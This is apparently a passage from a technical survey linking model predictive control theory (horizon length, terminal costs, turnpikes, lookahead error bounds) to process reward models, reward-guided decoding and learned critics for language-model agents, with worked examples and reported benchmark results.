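$$\alpha J \le V_N(x_0) \le V_\infty(x_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad J \le \frac{V_\infty(x_0)}{\alpha},$$

where $J$ is the total cost that the controller actually incurs. The second inequality holds because stage costs are never negative, so a shorter sum can't cost more at its best. With $\alpha = 0.5$, as Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2014), in *Predictive Control Algorithms*, point out, the controller pays at most double the optimum.

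In the scalar example, $\alpha$ is $-2.86$ at $N=2$, where the controller is unstable, and rises to 0.42 at $N=3$ and 0.92 at $N=4$. At $N=3$ the bound $V_\infty/\alpha$ is 24.3, compared with an actual cost of 18.54.

Calculating $\alpha$ in this way requires the solution of the planning problem. To find a sufficient horizon in advance, Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, assume that the system is easy enough to control. From any state $x$ there must be a sequence of actions whose stage costs satisfy

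$$\ell(x_n,u_n) \le C\sigma^n\,\ell^{*}(x), \qquad C \ge 1,\quad 0 < \sigma < 1.$$

Here $\ell^{*}(x)$ is the lowest possible stage cost in $x$, $C$ is the overshoot and $\sigma$ is the rate of decay. Total cost is then at most $c\,\ell^{*}(x)$ with $c = C/(1-\sigma)$, however long the window. Schurig and colleagues use an assumption of this kind on the total cost, and their horizon condition is

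$$N > 2 + \frac{\ln(c-1)}{\ln c - \ln(c-1)}.$$

The right-hand side grows roughly like $c \ln c$. (Whether agent tasks satisfy anything like this assumption is a separate question.)

Controllers need longer windows when costs overshoot, meaning that they must rise before they can fall. If $C=1$, the controller can start reducing the stage cost at once, and the formula of Grüne and colleagues then gives $\alpha = 1 - \sigma^N$, so any window of two or more steps is enough. In the scalar example, by contrast, the optimal first action raises the stage cost to 8.2 times its unavoidable minimum $x^2$. The repair agent faces a similar choice between a patch and a test.

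The condition can be very conservative because it has to cover every system with the same $c$. In the scalar example, $c = 10.29$, so the condition requires a window of 24 steps, though three are enough. For controllers that replan after each step, Grüne and colleagues report that the underlying criterion is tight, meaning that if it gives a negative $\alpha$, MPC fails to stabilise some system that satisfies the assumption.

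Schurig and colleagues show how to find $c$ for a network that moves goods towards one destination through links and stores of limited capacity. They construct a simple controller that respects the limits and calculate its total cost. The optimal cost can't be higher, so this cost gives a valid $c$. In their example $c = 6.4$, so a window of 12 steps guarantees stability. With 16 steps, the guaranteed $\alpha$ is 0.54. In simulation, the 16-step MPC controller had a cost of 56.5, about half the simple controller's 112.

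#### Carrying out more of the plan

Grüne and colleagues also vary the commitment length, partly because a controller that sends commands over an unreliable network may have to send several at once. For systems that satisfy the decay assumption above, the guaranteed $\alpha$ rises with the commitment length up to half the window. When the controller commits to half the plan, the sufficient window grows only like $1.39c$. For $c = 10.29$, it falls from 24 steps to 14.

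Braun and colleagues find a similar effect in a model of an electrical generator. When the controller updates its plan every 0.05 time units, their general formula requires a window of 2.6. When the controller carries out half of each plan, a window of 1.25 is enough. When they check the inequality directly at the states on their test grid, even shorter windows are enough, 0.45 with an update every 0.05 and 0.25 when the controller varies how much of each plan it carries out.

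But a better guarantee does not always mean a better controller. In the scalar example with $N=3$, the first planned action multiplies $x$ by 0.857 and the second by 1.5, because fewer future steps remain in the plan by then. A controller that replans after every step is stable, but one that carries out two steps before replanning multiplies $x$ by 1.29 per round, so $x$ grows without bound. Pannek and Worthmann look for conditions under which a controller can return to more frequent updates, to keep reacting quickly to disturbances, without losing the guarantee.

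They also show why checking progress less often can help. In a two-dimensional example with $N=3$, the relaxed inequality fails from some starting states even though the system is stable. The inequality holds from every state when it is checked over two steps, with the controller still replanning after each step. A temporary rise in $V_N$ therefore doesn't prove that the controller is failing.

### A weighted tail

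Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, combine the two approaches. Their controller plans $N+M$ steps and multiplies the stage costs of the last $M$ by a weight $w$:

$$\min \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + w \sum_{k=N}^{N+M-1} \ell(x_k,u_k).$$

This is the same as planning $N$ steps with the terminal cost $w V_M(x_N)$. Suppose $V_M$ satisfies the relaxed inequality with some $\alpha$ near the target, in the region $\Omega$ where $V_M \le \beta$. Multiplying the inequality by $w \ge 1/\alpha$ gives

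$$w V_M(x^{+}) \le w V_M(x) - w\alpha\,\ell \le w V_M(x) - \ell,$$

which is the condition of the terminal-cost theorem. The designer thus obtains a valid terminal cost without constructing one by hand.

The theorem also holds only if the plan ends in $\Omega$, which no constraint enforces. Perez and colleagues prove that an optimal plan that ends outside $\Omega$ stays outside it at every stage. If every stage outside $\Omega$ costs at least $d$, such a plan costs more than $Nd + w\beta$. So if the optimal plan costs no more than that, it must end in $\Omega$, and the guarantee applies.

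A larger weight enlarges the set of starting states for which this works. For a large enough $w$, the set includes every state from which some permitted plan reaches the interior region $V_M < \beta$ within $N$ steps. The total cost is at most $w V_\infty$, so this bound loosens as the weight grows. In the paper's numerical example, $M=6$, $N=10$ and $\alpha = 0.76$, so the smallest permitted weight is 1.31, but the example also includes plots of regions for weights up to 10,000.

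In the scalar example, a three-step tail has $\alpha = 0.42$, so $w$ must be at least 2.36. With this weight, the tail acts as a terminal cost of $18.54x^2$, above the true $10.29x^2$. One ordinary step plus this tail leads to a total cost of 10.72, compared with 10.49 for the unweighted four-step controller. In this case, the weight makes it possible to prove stability but raises the total cost by about 2%.

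### Goals that are not a setpoint

So far, the stage cost has been lowest at the target. A controller that maximises a factory's profit or minimises a building's energy bill has no such target in its stage cost. Engineers call this economic MPC.

*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example from investment. A company has capital $x$, which returns $5x^{0.34}$ after one period. The owner reinvests $u$ and consumes the rest, and the reward is the logarithm of consumption. Under the optimal plan for a long but finite horizon, the owner brings the capital close to 2.23, holds it there for most of the time and consumes everything at the end.

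This pattern is called the turnpike property. An optimal plan spends at most a fixed number of steps away from a certain steady state, however long the plan is. The name comes from road travel, where on a long trip it is faster to detour to the highway, stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the destination.

The turnpike explains how a controller with a short horizon can do well without a terminal cost. An owner who carried out each plan to the end would repeatedly consume all the capital, which is bad for a business that will carry on. But a controller that replans after each period never reaches the end of a plan. Its horizon must still be long enough for the first part of each plan to move toward the turnpike.

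The usual way to prove a turnpike is through strict dissipativity. Let $x^e$ be the steady state and $\ell^e$ its stage cost. The problem is strictly dissipative if there is a function $\phi$, bounded from below, such that

$$\phi(x^{+}) \le \phi(x) + \ell(x,u) - \ell^e - \rho(\lVert x - x^e\rVert)$$

for all permitted $x$ and $u$, where $\rho$ is zero at zero and increases without limit. One can think of $\phi$ as stored energy, and of $\ell - \ell^e$ as energy supplied. Away from the steady state, the system always loses some of it.

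Adding up the inequality over a plan of $T$ steps shows that its cost is at least

$$T\ell^e + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \rho(\lVert x_k - x^e\rVert) - \phi(x_0) + \phi(x_T).$$

If the system can reach $x^e$ at limited cost and stay there, the optimal plan costs at most $T\ell^e$ plus a constant. The sum of the $\rho$ terms is therefore bounded independently of $T$, and so is the number of steps the plan can spend far from $x^e$. *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* (2020) notes that strict dissipativity and the turnpike property are equivalent under technical assumptions.

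Grüne's second example has the same dynamics as the scalar system above, $x^{+} = 2x+u$, but the stage cost is only $u^2$, with $|x| \le 2$ and $|u| \le 3$. The task is to keep $x$ within its limits with as little effort as possible. Here $\phi(x) = -x^2/2$ works, since

$$\phi(x) + u^2 - \phi(2x+u) = \tfrac{3}{2}x^2 + 2xu + \tfrac{3}{2}u^2 \ge \tfrac{5}{6}x^2.$$

The best steady state is $x=0$, where no control is necessary. But each plan minimizes its objective by reducing the control near the end and letting $x$ drift to its limit of 2. With a five-step window and no terminal conditions, the replanning controller settles at about 0.19, where it has to keep applying control at every step. With a ten-step window it settles at about 0.006. If each plan must end at zero, the controller goes to zero.

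With suitable terminal conditions, the cost over $S$ steps exceeds the best cost of reaching the same neighbourhood of $x^e$ by at most $\delta_1(N) + \delta_2(S)$, both of which tend to zero as their arguments grow. Without terminal conditions, the excess can reach $S\,\delta_1(N) + \delta_2(S)$. A long window makes $\delta_1(N)$ small, but it still accumulates with every step of the run. Grüne emphasises that this accumulation is a real effect and not a weakness of the proof.

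The terminal-cost theorem also carries over if the designer replaces $\ell$ with $\ell - \ell^e$ in the condition on $F$. The proof adds $\phi(x) - \phi(x^{+})$ to every stage cost, making that cost positive away from the steady state, and adds $\phi$ to the terminal cost. When the costs are summed, these terms cancel except for $\phi(x_0)$, which the controller can't influence, so the optimal plan stays the same. The designer therefore never has to calculate $\phi$.

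### Error bounds for lookahead

We now return to maximising rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. The Singh–Yee bound from the previous section limits the reward an agent loses when it looks one step ahead with a value estimate $\hat V$ that is off by at most $\varepsilon$. A longer lookahead tightens the bound.

Suppose an agent plans $N$ steps ahead with a correct model and $\hat V$ as the terminal value, and replans after every step. Each step of planning replaces the estimate by the best available "reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimate at the next state", which multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. After $N-1$ such steps, the error is at most $\gamma^{N-1}\varepsilon$. The agent's first action is then a greedy choice with this improved estimate, so the Singh–Yee bound gives a loss of at most

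$$\frac{2\gamma^N\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that carries out all $N$ planned steps before planning again has a different bound. Each complete plan loses at most $2\gamma^N\varepsilon$, and the next one starts $N$ steps later. The largest loss $L$ therefore satisfies $L \le 2\gamma^N\varepsilon + \gamma^N L$, which gives

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma^N\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^N}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two bounds are as follows.

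| Horizon $N$ | Replan after every step | Carry out all $N$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 12.1 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is an error of 0.1% of the value range. With 50 steps of lookahead, the first bound still permits a loss of 12% of that range.

The literature does not always distinguish between the two policies. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey et al., 2018) describes a controller that executes only the first action, but states the second, much smaller bound for it. The proof of a related theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) refers to a policy that does not replan after its initial actions.

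The second bound does not hold for an agent that replans after every step. In a small counterexample, the agent can either finish a job for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0. After finishing, it passes through a chain of states $g_1, g_2, \dots$, all with value 0. The value estimate is exact except in $g_{N-1}$, where it is $\varepsilon$ too high, and in $g_N$, where it is $\varepsilon$ too low.

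If the agent finishes now, its plan ends in $g_N$ and has a predicted total of $1 - \gamma^N\varepsilon$. If it waits once and then finishes, the plan ends in $g_{N-1}$ and has a predicted total of $\gamma + \gamma^N\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N=50$, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.0083$ is enough to make waiting look better. The agent waits, replans, faces the same choice and waits again, so it never finishes and loses the entire reward of 1. The first bound allows a loss of 1.004, so it is almost tight, while the second would allow only 0.025. An agent that carried out its plan would wait once, finish and lose 0.01.

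Replanning therefore has a drawback when the terminal value is wrong, because the agent can act on the same error again at every step. However, the advantage of committing to a plan depends on a correct model. When outcomes are random, the plan in the second bound also has to specify how the agent will respond to each outcome. Lowrey and colleagues note that a fixed sequence of actions is as good as such a plan only in a deterministic system.

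Neither formula helps when $\gamma = 1$, because $\gamma^N$ is then 1 for any horizon and both denominators are zero. For a task that ends after $T$ steps, we can bound the loss directly. An agent that replans at every step loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step until its window reaches the end of the task, for a total of at most $2\varepsilon(T-N)$. An agent that completes each plan before replanning loses at most $2\varepsilon$ for each plan that stops short of the end. For $T=37$ and $N=10$, these limits are $54\varepsilon$ and $6\varepsilon$. If the outcome reward is 0 or 1, the loss can't exceed 1, so the first limit is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.019.

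Lowrey and colleagues tested how much a learned value helps in practice, which worst-case bounds do not show. They used simulated robots with an accurate model, and one task was to make a humanoid stand up from the floor. With a short window and no learned value, the planner found how to sit up quickly but not the longer series of movements needed to stand. With a learned terminal value and the same horizon, the humanoid stood up consistently. It also did so when the researchers removed all rewards inside a 64-step window and left only the learned value at its end.

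### Planning with an inaccurate model

So far, lookahead has used a correct model. Jiang and colleagues found in 2015 that an inaccurate model favours a shorter planning horizon. One reason is that prediction errors accumulate. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total. A lemma in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) then limits the error in the value of an $N$-step problem to

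$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon_P.$$

This is $45\varepsilon_P$ for ten steps and $1{,}225\varepsilon_P$ for fifty. Longer lookahead reduces the effect of errors in the terminal value but increases the effect of errors in the model, so the best horizon depends on which errors are worse. The theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* accounts for both kinds of error, and for a planner that fails to find the best plan.

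In the scalar example, a wrong model can make longer lookahead harmful. Suppose the controller's model is $x^{+} = 1.5x + u$, while the true system still doubles $x$, and the terminal cost is correct for the true system, $10.29x^2$. With $N=1$, the controller multiplies $x$ by 0.839 at each step, and the total cost from $x=1$ is 17.0. With $N=2$, the factor is 0.988 and the total is about 167. With $N=3$, the factor is 1.026 and $x$ grows without bound. The terminal cost correctly measures the future cost of being far from the target, and each extra planning step replaces part of that measure with the model's underestimate.

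## Whether a process reward can stand in for the remaining value

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring segment isn't necessarily short-sighted if its process reward measures the remaining value. But developers use the term "process reward" for at least five quantities, and some contain no information about the future.

### Five scores with one name

| Score | What it learns from | Whose future it includes |
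|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | Labels that mark steps as right or wrong | Nobody's |
| Full-response reward, applied to a partial text | Comparisons of finished responses | Nobody's, by design |
| Success under the base policy | Results of continuations that the base policy wrote | The base policy's |
| Success under the best continuation | The highest score among the possible next texts | That of the best possible policy |
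| Progress | Changes in an estimate of success | That of the policy behind the estimate |

A model of step correctness helps find errors in a solution, but a correct step may make no progress toward solving the problem. For example, a repair agent can list the contents of one folder after another without making a mistake or fixing anything.

Developers train a full-response reward model on pairs of finished responses to give the higher score to the one a person preferred. The model can also score an unfinished response, but nothing in its training determines what that score should be. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* cites an earlier result by Rashid and colleagues that such scores can be arbitrary.

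To estimate success under the base policy, developers can stop a solution partway, sample several continuations and count how many succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data with 16 continuations for each partial solution. Such counts are noisy. If two partial solutions have true success probabilities of 60% and 50%, counts out of 16 put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a PRM to estimate both the probability and its own uncertainty. When it chose among 16 finished solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model. Their selection rule also penalised uncertain steps, so the new training method may not explain the whole gain.

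*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train such a score without counting. The base policy writes a full response, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from each partial text in it. Training minimizes squared error, which is smallest when the scorer predicts the average, so with enough responses its prediction approaches the average reward of the base policy's continuations.

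Scoring a partial text by its best continuation requires a different training target. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* requires the score of a partial text to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applying this rule repeatedly gives each partial text the reward of its best completion. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) define value in the same way in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. This value is always 0 or 1 for a mathematical solution, because a correct ending either exists or does not. For an agent, it can fall between 0 and 1, because success may depend on things the agent doesn't control, such as hidden tests or other people's servers.

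Progress is the change in estimated success from one state to the next,

$$\delta_t = p_{t+1} - p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate before segment $t$. All candidates in the same state share the same $p_t$, so progress ranks them exactly as $p_{t+1}$ does. It differs from $p_{t+1}$ when a search compares texts that started from different states, or when an algorithm adds up scores. Over a whole run, progress adds up to the final result minus the initial estimate.

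### An exact score that picks the worse prefix

Suppose a repair agent can continue from either of two partial solutions.

| Prefix | Success under the base policy | Success under the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A: a small patch in one file | 60% | 60% |
| B: a half-finished rewrite of the module | 30% | 95% |

After A, success depends only on whether the hidden tests cover a certain case, so further work doesn't change the odds. After B, the agent succeeds 95% of the time if the next segment updates all the code that calls the module, and otherwise it fails. The base policy writes such a segment about 32% of the time, which gives the 30% in the table.

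An exact base-policy score ranks A above B, for the same reason it ranked the patch higher when the agent was bad at using tests. More training data would not change this, and the agent ends up 35 percentage points below the best policy. A score for the best continuation ranks B above A. Step correctness might not separate the two, since neither prefix contains an error.

The base-policy score does come with a guarantee. The base policy's chance of success before it chooses a segment is the average of its action values, and an average can't exceed the maximum:

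$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

So if the agent takes the top-scoring segment once and then returns to the base policy, it does at least as well as the base policy alone. The same argument applies at each later state, so an agent that always takes the top-scoring segment does at least as well as the base policy from every state, which is the policy-improvement theorem. The result also holds on average when the agent chooses among a few segments sampled from the base policy, because the best of several samples is at least as good as a single one.

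If the base policy chooses A and B equally often, it succeeds 45% of the time. Guidance raises this to 60%. The theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 45%, but it does not bound how far the result falls short of 95%.

Repeating the procedure can close the gap. The guided agent would pick the right segment after B, so its own chance of success from B is 95%. A score trained on the guided agent's continuations would therefore rank B higher in the next round. This is policy iteration, and in a finite problem with exact values it ends at an optimal policy. Training a PRM once on the base policy's continuations is a single round of this process.

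*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* argues that the value function should not depend on the base policy, since developers want to improve that policy. But the best continuation helps an agent only if the agent can find it. An agent that chooses B and then continues in its usual way succeeds only 30% of the time, half as often as after A.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, state that the ideal score for a search that commits to one partial text and returns one completion is the expected result under the policy that will write the rest. For a guided agent, that policy is neither the base policy nor the best possible one. If the agent samples $K$ candidates for each segment and recognises the good one if it appears, its chance of success after B is as follows.

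| Candidates per segment | Success after A | Success after B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 60% | 74% |

With three candidates, B becomes the better choice, although neither prefix has changed. A PRM that is exactly right for the base policy can therefore rank prefixes incorrectly for the agent that uses it.

Hariri and colleagues point out that when a search collects several completions and chooses among them at the end, the value of another completion depends on the ones already collected. They also warn against permanently discarding a partial text because of a low score. Doing so is safe only if a failed check guarantees that every possible completion fails, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

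### From the whole text to the next segment

The same problem appears in systems that sample segments instead of always taking the best one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, start from a standard target for a full response $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. High-reward responses become more likely, but responses that the base policy would rarely write remain relatively unlikely. To generate text piece by piece, the system needs the matching distribution for the next segment $c$ after a partial text $z$.

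1. Add up the target probabilities of all the full responses that begin with $z$. The result is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(z \mid x)\,W(z)$, where $W(z)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the base policy's completions of $z$.
2. Do the same for the longer text $zc$, and divide by the result for $z$. This gives the conditional probability of the segment,

$$\pi^{*}(c \mid x,z) = \pi_{\text{base}}(c \mid x,z)\,\frac{W(zc)}{W(z)}.$$

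3. Define $U(z) = \beta \ln W(z)$. Since $W(z)$ is the same for every candidate,

$$\pi^{*}(c \mid x,z) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(c \mid x,z)\, e^{U(zc)/\beta}.$$

Cascade Reward Sampling has $r(x,zc)$ in place of $U(zc)$ in the last formula. This is the step where a reward on the prefix replaces the value. The two are equal for the last segment, when nothing remains to be written, but the derivation gives no reason for them to be equal earlier. (The ratio in step 2 is a form of progress, since it compares the prospects after the segment with those before it.)

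Li and colleagues defend the replacement with empirical evidence. Their system ends a segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which usually happens when a new unit of meaning begins. In tests with llama-7b on a data set of conversations, the reward model's scores for partial texts correlated better with the final rewards when the texts were cut at these points than when they were cut at fixed lengths. They conclude that the reward model approximates the base policy's value function at these points.

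Even if that is so, their value function is the average of $r$ over completions, whereas $U$ is based on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives more weight to high rewards. An example from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* shows how much this can matter. After one prefix, the base policy writes a response with reward 6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half. After another, it always writes a response with reward 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so a base-policy score ranks the prefix of the best response below the other. But with $\beta = 1$, $U$ is 5.31 for the first prefix and 4 for the second.

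If the base policy is equally likely to write either prefix, the correct distribution favours the first by about 4 to 1. With average rewards in the formula, the result favours the second by about 55 to 1. As $\beta$ grows, the difference between $U$ and the average shrinks, and from about $\beta = 3$ both favour the second prefix. Mudgal and colleagues use the average deliberately, because their objective weighs reward against departure from the base policy one token at a time. They note that it differs from the objective for the whole sequence.

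Cascade Reward Sampling did perform well on its developers' measures. It took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses with llama-7b, compared with 235 for best-of-N. With a Mistral model, its responses received an average score of 12.49 from the reward model, compared with 7.61 for best-of-N, but GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated them only 7.65, compared with 7.45. The reward model's score is weaker evidence than GPT-4's rating because the reward model had also chosen the segments.

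### Training a reward model on prefixes

A reward model trained only on full responses never scores partial ones during training, so Rashid and colleagues developed PARGS, a method that trains on partial responses as well. When a person prefers one full response to another, PARGS treats each prefix of the preferred response as better than the same-length prefix of the other. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proves that this method can still fail.

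**Theorem 1.** Even with unlimited training and a flexible enough model, PARGS may give a prefix of the best response a lower score than some other prefix.

*Proof.* Let $y^{*}$ be the best response, and let the data contain three comparisons. In one, $y^{*}$ beats $y'$. In the other two, $y'$ beats $y''$ and $y'''$. Suppose that $y^{*}$, $y''$ and $y'''$ all start with the same $i$ tokens, while $y'$ differs from them at token $i$. At length $i$, the data then contain three comparisons between the same two prefixes. The prefix of $y^{*}$ wins one and loses two. PARGS fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one text beats another is $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A perfect fit requires

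$$\sigma\big(V(y^{*}_{1:i}) - V(y'_{1:i})\big) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

so the prefix of the best response scores lower, by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. $\square$

Every label in the proof is correct, and the model fits the labels perfectly. The prefix still gets the lower score because the data contain two bad endings for it and one good one. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because the score reflects how often people saw each ending. For the repair agent, "write a test first" could score low because most recorded runs that began this way were abandoned halfway.

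The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it happens often. If responses that begin well usually end well in the data, the scores may still be useful. But a PARGS score reflects how the training responses continued, and those responses may have come from neither the base policy nor the guided agent.

### Prefix-only and lookahead targets

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, compare guidance with and without the missing future term. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends a population of partial texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and from time to time copies the heavily weighted ones and drops others. Their target for a full text multiplies the base model's probabilities by a reward factor $\psi_t$ for each prefix. In the simplest case,

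$$\Pi(x_{1:T}) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t}).$$

A prefix-only method weights a partial text by the factors up to its current end. A lookahead method also multiplies by $L_t$, the product of all later factors, averaged over the model's continuations. With this term, the partial texts have exactly the same distribution as prefixes under the full target. If the only reward comes at the end, $L_t$ equals $W$ above. The prefix-only weights are then all equal until the last token, so they provide no guidance while the model is writing the text.

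The researchers estimate $L_t$ by sampling two continuations. To save computation, they leave it out of the ordinary weights and use it only when the method has copied a low-reward text and may rewrite its last block. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the full method beat the prefix-only version by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points across three 7-billion-parameter models. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the gain was 9.1 to 15.3 points.

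Markovic-Voronov and colleagues attribute these gains to lookahead, but the prefix-only version also lacked the rewriting step. A version that rewrote blocks without lookahead would have separated the two effects. The HumanEval result is also less informative about learned process scores because the reward came from running unit tests.

### A test on 23 sets of mathematics problems

Cinquin and colleagues tested whether a PRM is good enough to guide a search. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the PRM its developers had trained for it. The 23 problem sets ranged from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

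The experiment distinguishes three possibilities. If the PRM ranks partial solutions by their true value, greedy search is optimal, provided it samples enough candidates. If only the scores of finished solutions are informative, the method should generate full solutions and pick the best. The third possibility is in between, where the scores of partial solutions are useful but unreliable.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
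|---|---|---|
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, by final PRM score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 kept, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search, 8 candidates per step | 46.0% | 652 |

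No tree search beat best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8, respectively. Greedy search was significantly worse, by about one percentage point with six candidates, though it used the least compute. Best-first search always continues from the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, and it reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

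Cinquin and colleagues also tried a method that keeps sampling candidates until another sample is unlikely to be worth taking. It reached at most 71.4%, so a better search for high-scoring steps did not help. Raising the number of greedy candidates from 6 to 20 did not help either. The model often produced a correct solution that the PRM failed to pick, as the gap between 79.8% and 72.7% shows. These results suggest that the PRM's scores were a larger problem than a shortage of good candidates.

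The results varied across benchmarks. On one set of science and technology questions, Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without this set, the average for Monte Carlo tree search would be slightly higher than that for best-of-8. On the 2024 AIME, beam search solved 30.0% of the problems and best-of-8 solved 16.7%, a difference of only four problems out of 30. Monte Carlo tree search, as run here, uses PRM scores only for finished solutions, so its results provide little evidence about the scores of partial ones.

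The researchers then measured how well the PRM's score at each step predicted whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They took the lower correlation at earlier steps as a sign that the PRM assigns credit poorly to early steps.

Some decline is unavoidable, however, because even a perfect score would have a low correlation with the result early in a solution. If a score equals the base policy's exact chance of success, its correlation with the result is the standard deviation of the score divided by that of the result. This ratio is low early on, when most chances are still close to the average. The average solution also had only about ten steps, so the figure for ten steps from the end comes mostly from longer solutions, which may belong to harder problems. The correlation near the end is stronger evidence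 against the PRM, because the answer is nearly complete by then and an ideal score would have a correlation close to 1.

Cinquin and colleagues define value by the best continuation, but their correlation uses the continuation that the model wrote. A partial solution can have a value of 1 and still end in a wrong answer if the model makes a mistake later. The correlation is therefore a better test of a base-policy score than of a score for the best continuation.

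For most distances from the end, the PRM's scores also correlated better with correctness on the two problem sets it was trained on than on the others. These results come from one small model and one PRM, but for that pair they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the process reward supplies an accurate terminal value.

### Critics that predict an agent's success

The problem is harder in tasks with tool calls, because early actions can be dozens of turns away from the result. Reinforcement learning algorithms often use a critic, a learned value function, to decide which actions deserve credit. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, can rank actions in the household simulation ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop.

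The researchers stopped a run partway, sampled several possible actions and completed the task several times after each. They then checked whether each critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as their average results. The critics were less accurate for actions further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the furthest ones. Some of these critics still predicted the overall result moderately well, which is possible because a critic can learn that one shopping request is harder than another without learning which button to press.

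The continuations came from the agent's own policy, so the critics failed even as estimates of $Q^{\pi}$, which doesn't depend on the best continuation. Part of the failure may be due to the test. If an early action hardly changes the chance of success, a few continuations aren't enough to rank it reliably, and no critic would agree with that ranking much more often than chance.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability $p_t$ that the agent will complete the task. The training target for every step of a run is simply whether that run succeeded. SCALE then gives an action credit for the progress that follows it,

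$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{H-1} \lambda^{l}\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps left and the last $p$ is the actual result, 0 or 1. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much later changes count. With $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in predicted success matters. With $\lambda = 1$, all the intermediate predictions cancel except $p_t$, and the credit is the actual result minus the prediction. A small $\lambda$ makes the credit depend heavily on the critic's errors, while a large one makes it depend on luck later in the run.

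SCALE adds this credit to the ordinary PPO credit, with a weight that falls to zero if the success predictions are no better than always guessing the average success rate. The predictions are for the agent's current policy, and training keeps updating both the predictions and the policy. This is closer to repeated policy improvement than training a PRM once on a fixed base policy.

With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE reached the following success rates.

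| Benchmark | PPO | Best other method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.4% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 24.0% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 68.7% | 79.7% | 83.8% |

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications, the full method succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and PPO in 26.7%. Removing the success-based credit lowered the method's success rate to 44.0%, and limiting that credit to the immediate change in predicted success lowered it to 31.1%. The limited credit was also worse than no success-based credit on the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v4, at 39.8% compared with 46.3%.

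This fits the theory, since one-step progress relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, while the longer sum also contains later predictions and the actual result. But success prediction cannot explain all of SCALE's advantage over PPO. Without the success output, the agent still reached 39.9% on AppWorld, 13 points more than PPO. The experiments used the critic only to train agents, so they do not show how well it would choose actions at run time, when the agent must act on a prediction before it knows the result.

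## Lookahead and commitment in language models and agents

The designer of a planning agent has to choose a prediction horizon (how many steps to simulate) and a commitment length (how many to carry out before planning again). A repair agent could simulate five commands, then either run only the first and replan from its output or run all five before replanning.

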